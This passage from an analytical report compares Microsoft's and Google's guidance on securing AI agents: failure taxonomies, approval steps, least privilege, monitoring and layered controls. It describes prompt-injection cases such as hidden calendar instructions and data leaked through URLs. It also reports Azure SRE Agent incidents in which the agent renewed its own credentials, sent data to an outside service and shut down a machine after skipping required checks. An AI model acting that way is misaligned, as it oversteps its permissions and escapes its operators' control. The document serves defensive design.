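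Microsoft also writes that the year of testing "falsified" some of its predictions, but the announcement doesn't name them. It's unclear what they could be, because the first version gave no likelihoods. It listed failures only as possible, and a year without an example can't disprove that. Microsoft may mean that some failures turned out to be rarer, or harder to cause, than its team had expected. If developers knew which ones, they could spend less time testing for them and more on approval steps and memory. A team relying on the announcement alone has to plan for all 34 failures, without knowing which of the original 27 the testers looked for and didn't find.

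## Controls Microsoft recommends

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy names seven areas where developers can design against the failures it lists. Bryan and colleagues give each area a paragraph or two and report no tests of their advice. They discuss drawbacks for only one area, control of execution flow, but the other six have drawbacks too.

### Seven areas of design

Ideally, every agent has a unique identity, so that developers can give it separate permissions and see which agent did what. This helps against impersonation, incorrect permissions and missing accountability. The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone has to issue each identity, review its permissions and withdraw them when the company retires the agent. A compromised agent keeps its genuine identity, so checking identity alone won't reveal the compromise.

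Memory hardening protects against memory poisoning and theft. The developer separates kinds of memory, so that the agent doesn't trust everything it has stored, and lets each component read or write only the parts it needs. Users should be able to change stored entries, and the company needs a way to clean up after an attack. Authenticated memorisation and contextual validation, the two remedies from the email test, are forms of memory hardening. Agents that share less memory may have to look up the same fact twice, and memory checks sometimes reject genuine information.

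Control of execution flow means that ordinary software, rather than the model, makes some of the decisions. The software can require certain steps, such as a check for confidential data before an email leaves the company, and withhold tools or data when the agent shouldn't use them. Google's policy engine is a similar idea. This control helps against flow manipulation and excessive agency. In the dismissed employee's case, a rule could have blocked the dismissal function while the manager was only asking for advice. But an agent on a fixed path is less useful. If a supplier sends two invoices in one file and the path allows for only one, the agent may get stuck or leave the other unpaid. Bryan and colleagues leave this trade-off to developers because it depends on what the system is for.

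Environment isolation restricts what the agent can affect. Developers might limit the data it can access or the parts of a screen it can operate, or put a physical barrier between a robot and people. Isolation reduces the damage from most failures, including prompt injection, because it still works after the model has gone wrong. However, developers have to know in advance what a task requires. If they allow too little, users will ask for exceptions, and each exception weakens the isolation.

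The user interface has to give people enough information to consent to an action or check it afterwards. This addresses unclear approval requests and a lack of transparency. Bryan and colleagues warn that software has a poor record here, citing cookie banners and attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one. Adding detail doesn't always help, since users may skip a longer request.

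Logs hold the record behind what the interface shows and help security staff detect failures in time to respond. They would have helped the company that could not explain its annual rewards in court. But logs store sensitive material in one more place, and they don't prevent failures unless a person or program monitors them.

The last area is defence against indirect prompt injection. Developers limit how far the agent trusts outside data and use techniques that help the model tell data from instructions. No such technique is fully reliable yet, and an email assistant that distrusts all incoming mail can't do its job. Isolation and control of execution flow are therefore at least as important for preventing this failure.

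None of the seven areas does much to address a user's emotional attachment to an agent or a company's gradual loss of knowledge. Both failures can develop even if the agent never exceeds its permissions.

### Four additions from 2026

Microsoft's 2026 revision added four areas of controls, one of which is the supply chain. Microsoft recommends that companies keep an inventory of every plugin, MCP server, prompt template and tool description that each agent uses. Before installing plugins and servers, companies should verify where they come from and check their digital signatures. They should also scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions, lock each tool to a specific version and watch for changes. These measures address supply-chain compromise and MCP abuse. For example, locking the version of a currency converter prevents its description from changing unexpectedly.

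As with signed memory entries, a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is safe, since the publisher may be dishonest or someone may have stolen the key. Pinning versions also delays security fixes until someone has checked the new release.

The second addition concerns trust between agents. In high-risk systems, agents should prove their identity cryptographically, and every message between them should carry an identity claim that the recipient can verify. An orchestrator should not grant an agent extra permissions based on a role the agent claims to have. These controls address impersonation and trust escalation, but a compromised agent could still send false information under its real identity. Developers also have to manage keys for every agent. Microsoft warns that adding these checks after deployment costs substantially more than building them in from the start.

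To prevent session contamination, Microsoft recommends recording where each piece of content came from and keeping trusted instructions apart from retrieved material. In the supplier review, for example, these records could show whether the claim of a passed security check came from the supplier or from the company's own security team. Microsoft also recommends monitoring how content builds up during a session and limiting how much outside material can influence it. A strict limit could make an agent worse at long research tasks, which depend on outside material.

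The fourth addition is a stronger approval step, the control that Microsoft's testers defeated most consistently. They wore users down with repeated requests, influenced models that controlled when approval was requested, and reached harmful results through small steps that didn't seem to need review. Microsoft therefore recommends using fixed rules to determine when the agent must request approval, and having companies watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests. It also recommends changing the request itself.

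### An approval request, taken apart

Suppose an email from a supplier gives new bank details and requests prompt payment and a copy of the contract. The assistant prepares everything and asks its user, "May I finish the supplier update?" The user would be approving four actions, though the question makes them sound like one harmless task.

Under Microsoft's rules, the system splits the request into these actions, describes each from the underlying tool call and sets the level of approval by how reversible the action is and how much damage it could do. Microsoft doesn't prescribe particular levels, but a company might choose these:

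| Action in the tool call | Can the company undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's invoice | Nothing to undo | None, but the system logs it |
| Replace the account number ending in 4471 with one ending in 9038 | Yes, until someone pays into the new account | One click |
| Pay €18,400 to the account ending in 9038 | Often not, once the money has left | Separate approval, after the user phones the supplier on a known number |
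| Email the contract to an address outside the company | No | Separate approval, with the recipient and attachment shown |

The assistant's question mentioned neither the new account nor the outside recipient. The question may have been too brief, or an instruction in the email may have influenced its wording. Software that builds the request from the tool calls avoids both problems, because the payment tool can't run without an account number.

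Even when the actions are split, a busy user might approve both without noticing that together they send money to whoever wrote the email, because companies change account numbers and pay invoices every day. Microsoft's testers exploited the same kind of gap with their small steps. The approval screen should therefore also show the combined result, which here is a payment to an account that came from an email and that nobody has confirmed.

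*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of a screen that works roughly this way. The screen restates what the user wanted, ties the review to the exact action and shows the combined consequence. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log. The sample was small, so the difference in approval rates is uncertain.

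Even an accurate description based on the tool call can tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that many approval requests show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### How carefully people review requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study, directly measures how well approval requests work. When an agent asked permission for actions that went beyond its task, people in the group that relied on approval requests allowed 96 of 238 (40.3%). Requiring approval therefore stopped more than half of these actions, so it is worth having, but it is a weak last line of defence. In Motwani's memory tests, the simulated user approved only one bad request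 in ten. Real users may well do worse, although the two studies used different requests.

The study also tested having people write their own permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval requests did. Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a company can't assume that users will protect themselves better by writing rules once than by answering repeated approval requests.

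Other studies suggest why people approve so many requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample was small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the exact shares are a poor guide to the wider public. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that asks less often after repeated approvals could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests.

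Refusing requests doesn't always give people clear control over an agent either. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had meant to set.

Some people turn approval off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the system had approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had chosen a mode that never asks. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31, and some reports involved both problems. These figures come from reports of trouble, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they do show that a product can have an approval step that fails to protect users.

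Asking users fewer, better questions seems more promising. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, which lets users grant permission within a defined boundary and reuses that permission for later actions inside it. Participants chose these limited permissions in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% in the ordinary design, and ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking again. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it. This is good evidence that people will use limited permissions if the interface makes them easy, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a harmful request.

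Commercial products mostly offer less. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and products, found that the commercial agents it evaluated relied heavily on asking users for approval. Often the only alternative was a judge model, a separate language model that decides whether an action is acceptable. Users might have little or no control over this model.

### Moving control out of the model

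Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) also object to relying on approvals. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* describes a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. They argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. They prefer to limit what the agent's environment allows, using controls that the agent can't reach.

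Four incidents led them to this design, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its access to GitHub expired during an early test, the agent worked out the login process from its own source code. It got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for reuse.
- Asked to read a screenshot, it had no tool for images, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
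- It found a password or similar secret in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- It had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, but the agent remembered a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

The team responded with four layers of control. The first separates the agent's reasoning from its tools and code, which now run in an isolated virtual machine. The software that enforces the rules runs outside that machine, so code written by the agent can't change it. Microsoft's *Security overview*, part of the product's documentation, describes the same separation.

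The second layer keeps credentials out of the virtual machine. A tool receives a single-use token that is useless by itself and works for only one call, one destination and one operation. Software at the boundary checks the request and only then adds the real credential. This would have prevented the GitHub incident, but it doesn't cover secrets that turn up in a customer's code or logs. The team was still testing a filter for those secrets internally.

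The third layer determines which actions need a person's approval. Under the August 2026 rule, the agent could read freely but needed approval for every change, and the system blocked deletions. The team wants to replace this rule with a separate guard that evaluates each action, its target and the evidence supporting the action. The agent could then restart a test machine without approval if the evidence was current, but would need review to shut down an important machine after an incomplete check. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of the design. They also say the agent already takes low-risk actions by itself after an incident, which is hard to reconcile with requiring approval for every change unless those actions only read data.

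In the fourth layer, a person's role determines which tools, memories and credentials are available in their session, so someone with few permissions can't use a colleague's permissions through the agent. This applies the taxonomy's advice on identity and memory to an agent shared by a team.

The design is a sensible response to the incidents, but Mehta and Agarwal give no figures for how many harmful actions it has stopped or how much work it has delayed. They report two gaps, which the team says it has closed. The agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool through another route, and a connected MCP server could start doing more after the team had approved it. Two months earlier, Microsoft had advised companies in its taxonomy to watch for this kind of change in MCP servers.

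A customer's settings matter too. Mehta and Agarwal write that the system blocks outbound connections by default, which would have stopped the screenshot upload. But in June 2026, another part of Microsoft's documentation, *Network integration*, listed unrestricted access as the default and recommended it only for short-lived test systems without sensitive data. Microsoft may have changed the default by August, or the two texts may describe different parts of the system. A customer would have to check which setting applied.

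### Deployed agents as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft extended this approach to agents across a whole company. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes treating AI models as insider risks, much as companies treat employees with access to important systems. He argues that a model can be dangerous without being malicious, because any capable actor can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He therefore recommends that companies assume a model is compromised, contain it from the start, and ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task.

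Nine days later, Microsoft announced new controls, including Guardian Agents, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). The controls are part of Project Perception, a security system Microsoft had introduced in July. According to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026), the system combines information from identity, data, network and other security tools to find a company's agents and estimate the risk of what each is trying to do. Guardian Agents supervise those agents and intervene as the risk rises. The new controls can block an agent from making changes, shut it down or require a person to step in, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026).

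Microsoft is also expanding its security products to discover 60 types of local agent, up from 25, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*. Each agent can have an identity separate from its user's. The wider discovery is a practical improvement on the first version's advice, because a company can't assign permissions to an agent it doesn't know it has.

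Guardian Agents could leave a company with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", where one model watches another and nobody can fully explain either. He therefore wants the controls on access and actions to be outside the model. He also wants models' reasoning to be visible, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently reflect what the model is doing. Microsoft's answer is to combine Guardian Agents with fixed controls and human decisions. The fixed controls matter most when a Guardian Agent misjudges a risk, since they don't depend on its judgement.

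Lagonsin's account of the system does not report how many harmful actions Guardian Agents stop or how often they interrupt legitimate work. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in these controls, because it sells Agent 365, its system for managing agents, as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 suite. The October announcement added features to both that suite and Project Perception. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommended a distinct identity, an accountable owner and limited permissions for every agent, enforced by controls outside the model. Governments that adopted this advice would probably increase demand for Microsoft's products. The advice may still be right, and Nadella traces its central idea, that a program must not be able to tamper with the controls on it, to security work from the 1970s. But Microsoft has published no comparison to help a company choose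 between Guardian Agents and a simpler set of fixed permissions.

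## Google's three principles: human controllers, limited powers, observable actions

Microsoft's revised taxonomy lists 34 ways for an agent to fail. Díaz and colleagues name only two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, and propose three principles to reduce both.

### Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure

A rogue action is anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. An attacker can cause one with hidden instructions. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes a calendar invitation containing a hidden rule that makes a home assistant open the front door whenever the user says a certain unrelated word. The user may not say the word for days, so the open door seems to have nothing to do with the invitation.

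Rogue actions also happen without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". If the user knows two people called Mike, the agent may pick the wrong one and send him confidential information. An agent may also buy something by accident if it misunderstands a button on a complicated website.

Sensitive data disclosure happens when an agent reveals private or confidential information to someone who shouldn't have it. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make the agent look up private data and leak it by including it in a URL the agent then visits. The damage is often irreversible because a leaked trade secret or diagnosis can't be made secret again.

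An agent can also wrongly disclose data when no attacker is involved. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, consider a request to send a client's insurance information to a coworker on Slack. The request alone doesn't show whether the agent should send it. Even if the agent finds the right coworker and file, sending the file could be wrong, for instance if the coworker isn't assigned to that client.

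The two risks overlap, and the email to the wrong Mike is an example of both. They are also little help in finding causes, because Google counts a hidden instruction, an ambiguous name and a misread button all as sources of rogue actions, even though each needs a different fix. Microsoft's longer list is better for finding out why an agent failed, but Google's is easier to remember when deciding what an agent may do.

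The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes much the same two dangers: access to private data and consequential actions outside an agent's intended scope. Google helped found the forum, so the overlap is more a sign of industry agreement than independent confirmation.

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also make it risky. Their principles therefore allow agents to do some serious work, but are meant to ensure that a person is in charge, that the agent has only the powers it needs at the time, and that people can see what it does.

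### Human controllers

The first principle requires every agent to have a defined set of human users who control it. The system must reliably distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads. For example, if the user of an email assistant receives a supplier's message saying "please send the contract today", the system must not mistake it for an instruction from the user, who is the assistant's controller.

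In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), Díaz and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether their agent can "clearly distinguish trusted user inputs from potentially untrusted contextual inputs". The software developer Simon Willison objects to this way of presenting the requirement. He argues that unambiguous separation is impossible, so the question implies a solution that doesn't exist. Soon after posing the question, Díaz and colleagues concede that current language models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt.

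The principle is easier to defend if it applies to the software around the model. An application can record which words the user typed and which came from an email, even if the model confuses the two. It can then prevent an email from authorising a payment, whatever the model outputs. Google calls for infrastructure that fits this reading, including secure channels for users' commands, separate identities for agents and ways for users to give consent.

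Willison contrasts Google's approach with a stricter rule from another 2025 paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. An assistant could read the supplier's email and draft a reply, but the email could never cause it to send the contract. This gives much firmer protection than Google's wording, but it also rules out some of the work people want agents to do, such as handling routine requests while they are away.

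Some outside instructions are harmless, however. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* introduces a workshop report on agents that Google published in October 2026. According to Park's Korean summary of the report (2026), one of its examples is a comment on a children's web service that asks people not to swear. An agent posting there should comply, even though its user never mentioned swearing. Blocking every outside instruction would therefore make the agent behave worse in some cases. The report proposes judging whether the resulting action suits the situation, which is harder than determining where the instruction came from.

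The first principle also requires explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising a significant payment or changing security settings. With the two Mikes, confirmation would help only if the screen showed a surname or an address, because most users would approve "Send the update to Mike?" without hesitation.

Google's documents differ on when an agent should ask the user for confirmation. The 2025 paper reserves confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, but *Focus on Agents* calls for approval of any action that alters user data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. An assistant that followed the broader rule would ask before sending any reply or changing the calendar. Users already approve many requests they should refuse, and more requests would probably make them less careful.

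Irreversibility alone is a poor test for when an agent should need the user's approval, because most emails are harmless even though nobody can reliably take them back. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is more practical because it gives the user the final decision on state-changing or irreversible actions with high consequences. Someone still has to decide which consequences are high, since a €200 payment may be trivial for a company but serious for a student.

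Agents that serve a whole team need their own identities and clear rules about whose permissions apply. According to a Google Cloud paper on applying SAIF, an agent can log in to other systems as itself if all its users have the same permissions. If their permissions differ, the agent has to pass on the identity of the person asking. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same HR agent, but only Ana is allowed to see salaries. If the agent passes on Ben's identity, the salary database can refuse his request even if the agent would have granted it.

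Passing on the user's identity controls what the agent can look up, but not who sees the answer. Ana could ask a legitimate question about salaries in a channel that Ben also reads. The agent would have to check who can see its reply and keep Ana's questions out of the memory it uses for Ben. Díaz and colleagues ask developers how they keep users' memories separate, and they want users to understand how a shared configuration could change an agent's behaviour. For instance, a colleague's custom prompt for expense claims might tell the agent to approve small claims automatically.

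Giving each agent its own name and account does little to help if the platform lets one agent control another. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's own AI platform. One compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

### Limited powers

The second principle limits what an agent can do and which resources it can use, according to its purpose and how much risk its user accepts. A research agent, for example, should not be able to change financial accounts. This part of the principle is ordinary least privilege. Chuvakin (2025) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google Cloud newsletter, that security leaders are often surprised by how much a "1980s-style" control helps secure the agents of the 2020s.

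Google goes beyond ordinary least privilege by asking for permissions that change with the task. Normally an administrator works out everything a program needs and grants it permanently. A general office assistant needs a great deal over the course of a month, so its permanent permissions are broad, and an injected instruction can use any of them at any time. With task-based permissions, the system switches off whatever the current request doesn't need. For an office assistant, the difference might look like this:

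| Power | Permanent permissions | Summarise today's email | Tell a supplier when payment will arrive | Write a poem for a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | All messages | Today's messages | The supplier's thread | None |
| Look up invoices | All invoices | None | This supplier's invoices | None |
| Send email | To anyone | No | One reply to the supplier | No |
| Delete files | Yes | No | No | No |

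Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward other companies' invoices to a stranger. While the assistant works on the reply, it can't open those invoices or write to anyone but the supplier, so the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The assistant could still give the supplier the wrong payment date, because the task requires it to send a reply.

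The permanent permissions remain an upper limit. An agent must not be able to raise its privileges beyond what someone has explicitly authorised in advance. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent came close to raising its own privileges when it initiated the renewal of its expired GitHub access, although a researcher completed the login.

Users must also be able to inspect the authority they have given an agent and revoke it. To support this, Google wants systems that verify each agent's identity, check what it may do and record what it did, along with isolated environments that contain its actions. Agents should also use scoped tokens instead of passwords. A scoped token grants limited access, such as to a user's calendar but not their email, and the user can cancel it without changing their password.

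Cancelling a token stops new access, but the agent may already have stored what it read. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) says the workshop report's term for such leftovers is "ghost". For example, an assistant might read an email about the user's salary and save a summary in its long-term memory. If the user later deletes the email, the summary remains, and the agent could still pass it on. To take back access completely, the system would need to know which memories came from which source. The source labels in Motwani's memory tests tracked this for documents that someone later withdrew.

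Task-based permissions can also fail to prevent harm that builds up over several tasks. In another of the workshop's examples, an assistant tells a restaurant about the user's dietary restrictions and a pharmacy about their medication schedule. Each business gets only the information it needs, but a third party who sees both disclosures could work out the user's illness without the assistant ever mentioning a diagnosis. To prevent this, the system would have to check each disclosure against earlier ones, and keeping that history creates another store of sensitive data.

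The hardest part is deciding what the current task is. Willison calls task-based permissions intriguing but finds it hard to see how they could work well in practice. The only method he can think of uses more AI to adjust permissions to the perceived task, and a prompt injection could influence that AI too. Hidden text that misrepresented the task could then widen the agent's permissions, so the attacker wouldn't need to bypass its limits.

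*Focus on Agents*, Google's later guidance, addresses part of this objection by recommending that permissions adapt to the user's query and to trusted contextual information. A supplier's email would not count as trusted. This approach works well when the user asks for a poem, because the request contains all the information the system needs.

It works less well when the user says "deal with the supplier's email". The email determines whether the task requires a payment, a contract or only a polite reply, but the system is supposed to distrust the email. The system could start with few permissions and ask the user for more, but that brings back the problem of too many requests. Or it could let the email influence the permissions and accept some of the risk that Willison describes. A reasonable compromise would be to let untrusted text narrow the agent's powers but never widen them without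 the user's consent.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues that general agents will meet more situations than people can write rules for in advance. It presents Conseca, a system that uses a separate security policy for each purpose. The paper also concedes that some agents may not become so general. An agent that only checks invoices, for example, has one task, so its permanent permissions can already match that task, and a company gains little by adding a system that guesses the agent's purpose.

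Google continues to recommend the idea. Amanda Walker, a senior engineering director at the company, included "intent-based scoping" among the practical measures in a November 2026 talk, announced in QCon San Francisco's *Agentic Trust* (2026). The same month, Pogorelec's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) reported that Google was previewing a judge model for checking tool calls. At least some of Google's controls therefore add the extra layer of AI that worries Willison.

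### Observable actions

The third principle requires that people be able to inspect an agent's actions and, where feasible, its planning. The system should log the agent's inputs, the tools it called, the parameters it passed, the outputs and, ideally, the intermediate reasoning. With the two Mikes, the log would show which address the agent chose and whether its search had returned more than one person. Without the log, the company might not learn that the agent had written to the wrong Mike unless he replied.

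Willison praises the principle of observable actions more warmly than the other two. He was already frustrated by systems that hide what they are doing, because they make mistakes harder to spot. Google's paper convinced him that there is also a strong security argument for observability, since users of an opaque system are less likely to notice that a prompt injection has succeeded.

Companies have to protect these logs and switch some of them on. Google Cloud records administrative activity by default, but recording access to data is optional. A customer who relied on the defaults could see that someone had changed an agent's settings, but might not be able to tell which files the agent had read.

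Google also wants each action available to an agent to have a description of its properties, such as whether it only reads something or changes it, and whether it handles sensitive data. Software can use these descriptions to let an agent read freely but stop it before it makes a change. A person investigating an incident can use them to find, say, the three changes in a log of sixty steps. Chuvakin calls the descriptions "action manifests" and says they also cover an action's effects, authentication and data types.

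Actions that read data can be hard to separate from actions that change things. An agent reads a web page by opening it, but if the address contains a customer's account number, the agent also sends that number to the site's owner. A useful label therefore has to state whether an action sends anything outside the system. The label also has to be accurate, because a dishonest developer could mark a harmful tool as read-only.

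Logged reasoning is less reliable than logged actions. Software outside the model can record a tool call as it happens, but the model writes the reasoning text, which may leave out what influenced a decision. Nadella also acknowledges this problem. Users may see even less of the reasoning, because Google Cloud suggests showing them "thought summaries" from its Gemini models, and a summary can omit a step that the full text contained.

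An agent's reasoning is still worth logging. If the agent writes that it is forwarding a file because of an instruction in an email, investigators will probably find the cause within minutes. But a log with no such sentence doesn't prove that the agent acted properly, so alarms should depend mainly on what the agent did, and investigators can use the reasoning for clues.

Even a complete and accurate log is of limited use if nobody can read it in time. At the November conference, Walker described agents as an insider risk operating at machine speed, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, a minute of the agent's work takes five minutes to review. A company with 50 such agents would need 250 people doing nothing else. If labels show that only two of the 20 actions change anything or send data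 out, 25 people are enough, though few companies would pay for even that many.

Google's self-assessment also accepts what it calls human-on-the-loop supervision. The term usually means that a person watches the agent and can intervene, but doesn't approve each action. This keeps the agent fast and works well when someone can undo its mistakes, such as a wrongly sorted folder. It is a poor safeguard against disclosure, because a confidential file may already be in someone else's inbox by the time the person reacts.

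Chuvakin (2025), in *AI agent security*, also suggests that if a job becomes too complex for a person to oversee, the company should break it into smaller tasks for several agents. Each agent is then easier to understand, but there is just as much work to review, and agents may misunderstand each other or lose track of which data is confidential at every handover. Splitting the job makes most sense if it confines the dangerous powers to one small agent that people can supervise closely.

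### Whose responsibility, and whose intent

A month after Google's paper came out, threat modelling specialist Adam Shostack reviewed it in *Google's approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Shostack found that the paper has the main components of a threat model, although Google doesn't call it one. Developers can use the paper as a template and fill in the threats to their own agent. Buyers can use it to judge whether Google's technology meets their needs and which controls they would have to add themselves.

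Shostack mocked the second principle for stating the obvious, but then gave a good reason for stating it, which is that nobody seems to have set a similar rule for MCP. MCP lacked strong authentication and authorisation, so Shostack expected developers to invent their own and many of them to do it badly.

Shostack also makes two criticisms in the review. One is that the paper should be clearer about who has to do what. He thinks most of Google's advice on testing is addressed to its customers, yet the passage ends with Google's own programme for rewarding outside researchers who find flaws. A customer could easily conclude that Google is doing the testing.

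Google's later documents are much clearer about who is responsible for what. *Focus on Agents* assigns user control, permissions and observability to "model consumers", the organisations that use a model in their products. The Google Cloud paper separates what Google does for each control from what the customer should consider. It also says that the application's developer is mainly responsible for getting users' consent to actions. A company that buys Google's platform therefore still has to build the confirmation step itself to meet the first principle.

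The other criticism concerns the word "alignment", which the 2025 paper uses to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match the user's intent. Shostack asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy someone a ticket. The traveller may want the cheapest convenient flight, while Expedia might earn more from another one. Shostack also points out that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has elsewhere defined alignment in terms of human values and societal goals, and misalignment in terms of the developer's intent.

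Google's three principles don't settle whose intent the agent should follow. The traveller makes the request and is presumably a controlling user, but Expedia writes the system instructions that set the agent's purpose and limits. Someone reading a good log could see that the agent passed over a cheaper flight, but couldn't tell whether that was a rogue action without knowing whose intent the agent was supposed to follow.

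### Google's guidance since 2025

Google announced version 2.0 of SAIF on 6 October 2025 (C# Corner, 2025). Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* presents the new version with a map of AI risks. Google also gave the data behind the map to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The Japanese version of the announcement adds that the security features Google is rolling out across its agents apply the three principles. This was a stronger commitment than in May, when Google called the principles part of an "aspirational" framework, but a company's description of its own products is weaker evidence than an outside test.

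The *Agent Risk Self Assessment* turns the guidance into seven yes-or-no questions for security staff. Three cover identity and authorisation, observability, and user control, and correspond roughly to the principles. The other four cover protections built into the model, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and tests with prompt injection. The assessment then lists the measures a company has in place and those it should consider.

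Asking these yes-or-no questions is a quick way to discover that an agent has no log, but companies with very different controls can give the same answer. For example, a company whose agent asks permission for everything and one whose agent asks a few well-chosen questions would both answer yes on user control. The question about authorisation covers only ordinary least privilege, not permissions that change with the task. The entry on testing just repeats its question, while the other six briefly explain how the measure helps.

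Google's largest addition is the workshop report of October 2026. Park describes a 116-page document with 66 authors from Google and several universities, based on a workshop in New York the previous November. It sets out 51 open problems and contains no new model or performance figures. It covers failures with and without an attacker, so an agent that leaks data has failed at privacy whether it misunderstood an instruction or an attacker tricked it.

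The workshop report builds on contextual integrity, a theory by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the report. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the context in which someone originally shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. A fixed rule that allows or forbids sharing health data can't express that difference. The report extends the theory to actions other than sharing information and calls the result contextual security.

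This changes what counts as a rogue action. The self-assessment defines one as an operation that doesn't match the user's intent. By the workshop's standard, an agent can do what its user asked and still act wrongly. In one of the report's cases, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website to book its user a class. The new standard also partly answers Shostack, since social norms can override the wishes of both the user and the developer. But someone has to decide what the norms are, and Expedia and its customers might disagree about how hard an agent should look for a cheaper flight.

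Researchers also disagree about whether the theory suits agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some want to revise, supplement or replace it, while others think its basic intuition is sound and only its application has to change. An agent may work in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, so the relevant norms can be hard to identify in advance. For instance, an assistant that arranges cover for a sick employee deals with medical privacy, office routine and perhaps friendship in a single message.

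Google nevertheless sees contextual integrity as a practical tool. Its *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, which appears in a conference workshop programme, calls fixed, binary rules insufficient for autonomous agents. It proposes using the theory to teach agents to recognise norms and to benchmark how well they handle data. This seems promising for clear cases such as the doctor and the employer. But a benchmark needs agreed answers, and in disputed cases its writers would be choosing the norms themselves.

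In May 2025, Díaz and colleagues promised a "comprehensive whitepaper" with more technical detail. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have appeared, though Google's own descriptions make this harder to confirm. Chuvakin called the May paper "a comprehensive guide" a month after its release, and *Focus on Agents* refers readers to a "detailed white paper on agent security", which may be the same 17 pages. Chuvakin's summary also mentions action manifests, a term the May paper doesn't use, so Google may have had a fuller draft at the time. The Google Cloud paper supplies some of the missing detail for Google Cloud customers, but developers still have no complete instructions from Google for building permissions that adjust to the task.

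## How Google enforces the principles in layers

Díaz and colleagues propose enforcing Google's three principles with two layers of defence. One layer applies fixed rules in ordinary software, and the other uses AI models to judge what the agent reads and plans. They argue that neither layer is enough alone.

Fixed rules can't take context into account. A rule against sending files outside the company prevents leaks, but it also stops an assistant from sending a customer the contract they are waiting for. A model can consider who the customer is and what the user asked for, but prompt injection can mislead it, so nobody can guarantee that its decision is right. Google therefore wants rules to prevent the worst outcomes and models to handle cases the rule writers didn't foresee.

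The layers work best together when they fail for different reasons. A rule usually fails because its writer overlooked something, while a model can fail because of a cleverly worded email, and the same email may well cause a second model to fail.

### Fixed rules at a checkpoint

If a shopping agent tries to buy a $240 office chair, its model generates a call to the purchase tool with the product and price. The call first goes to a policy engine, which is software outside the model. The engine assesses how risky the action is, for instance whether it costs money and whether it can be undone. It also takes into account the situation and possibly the agent's earlier actions, such as whether it has just read untrusted data. The engine then allows the purchase, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

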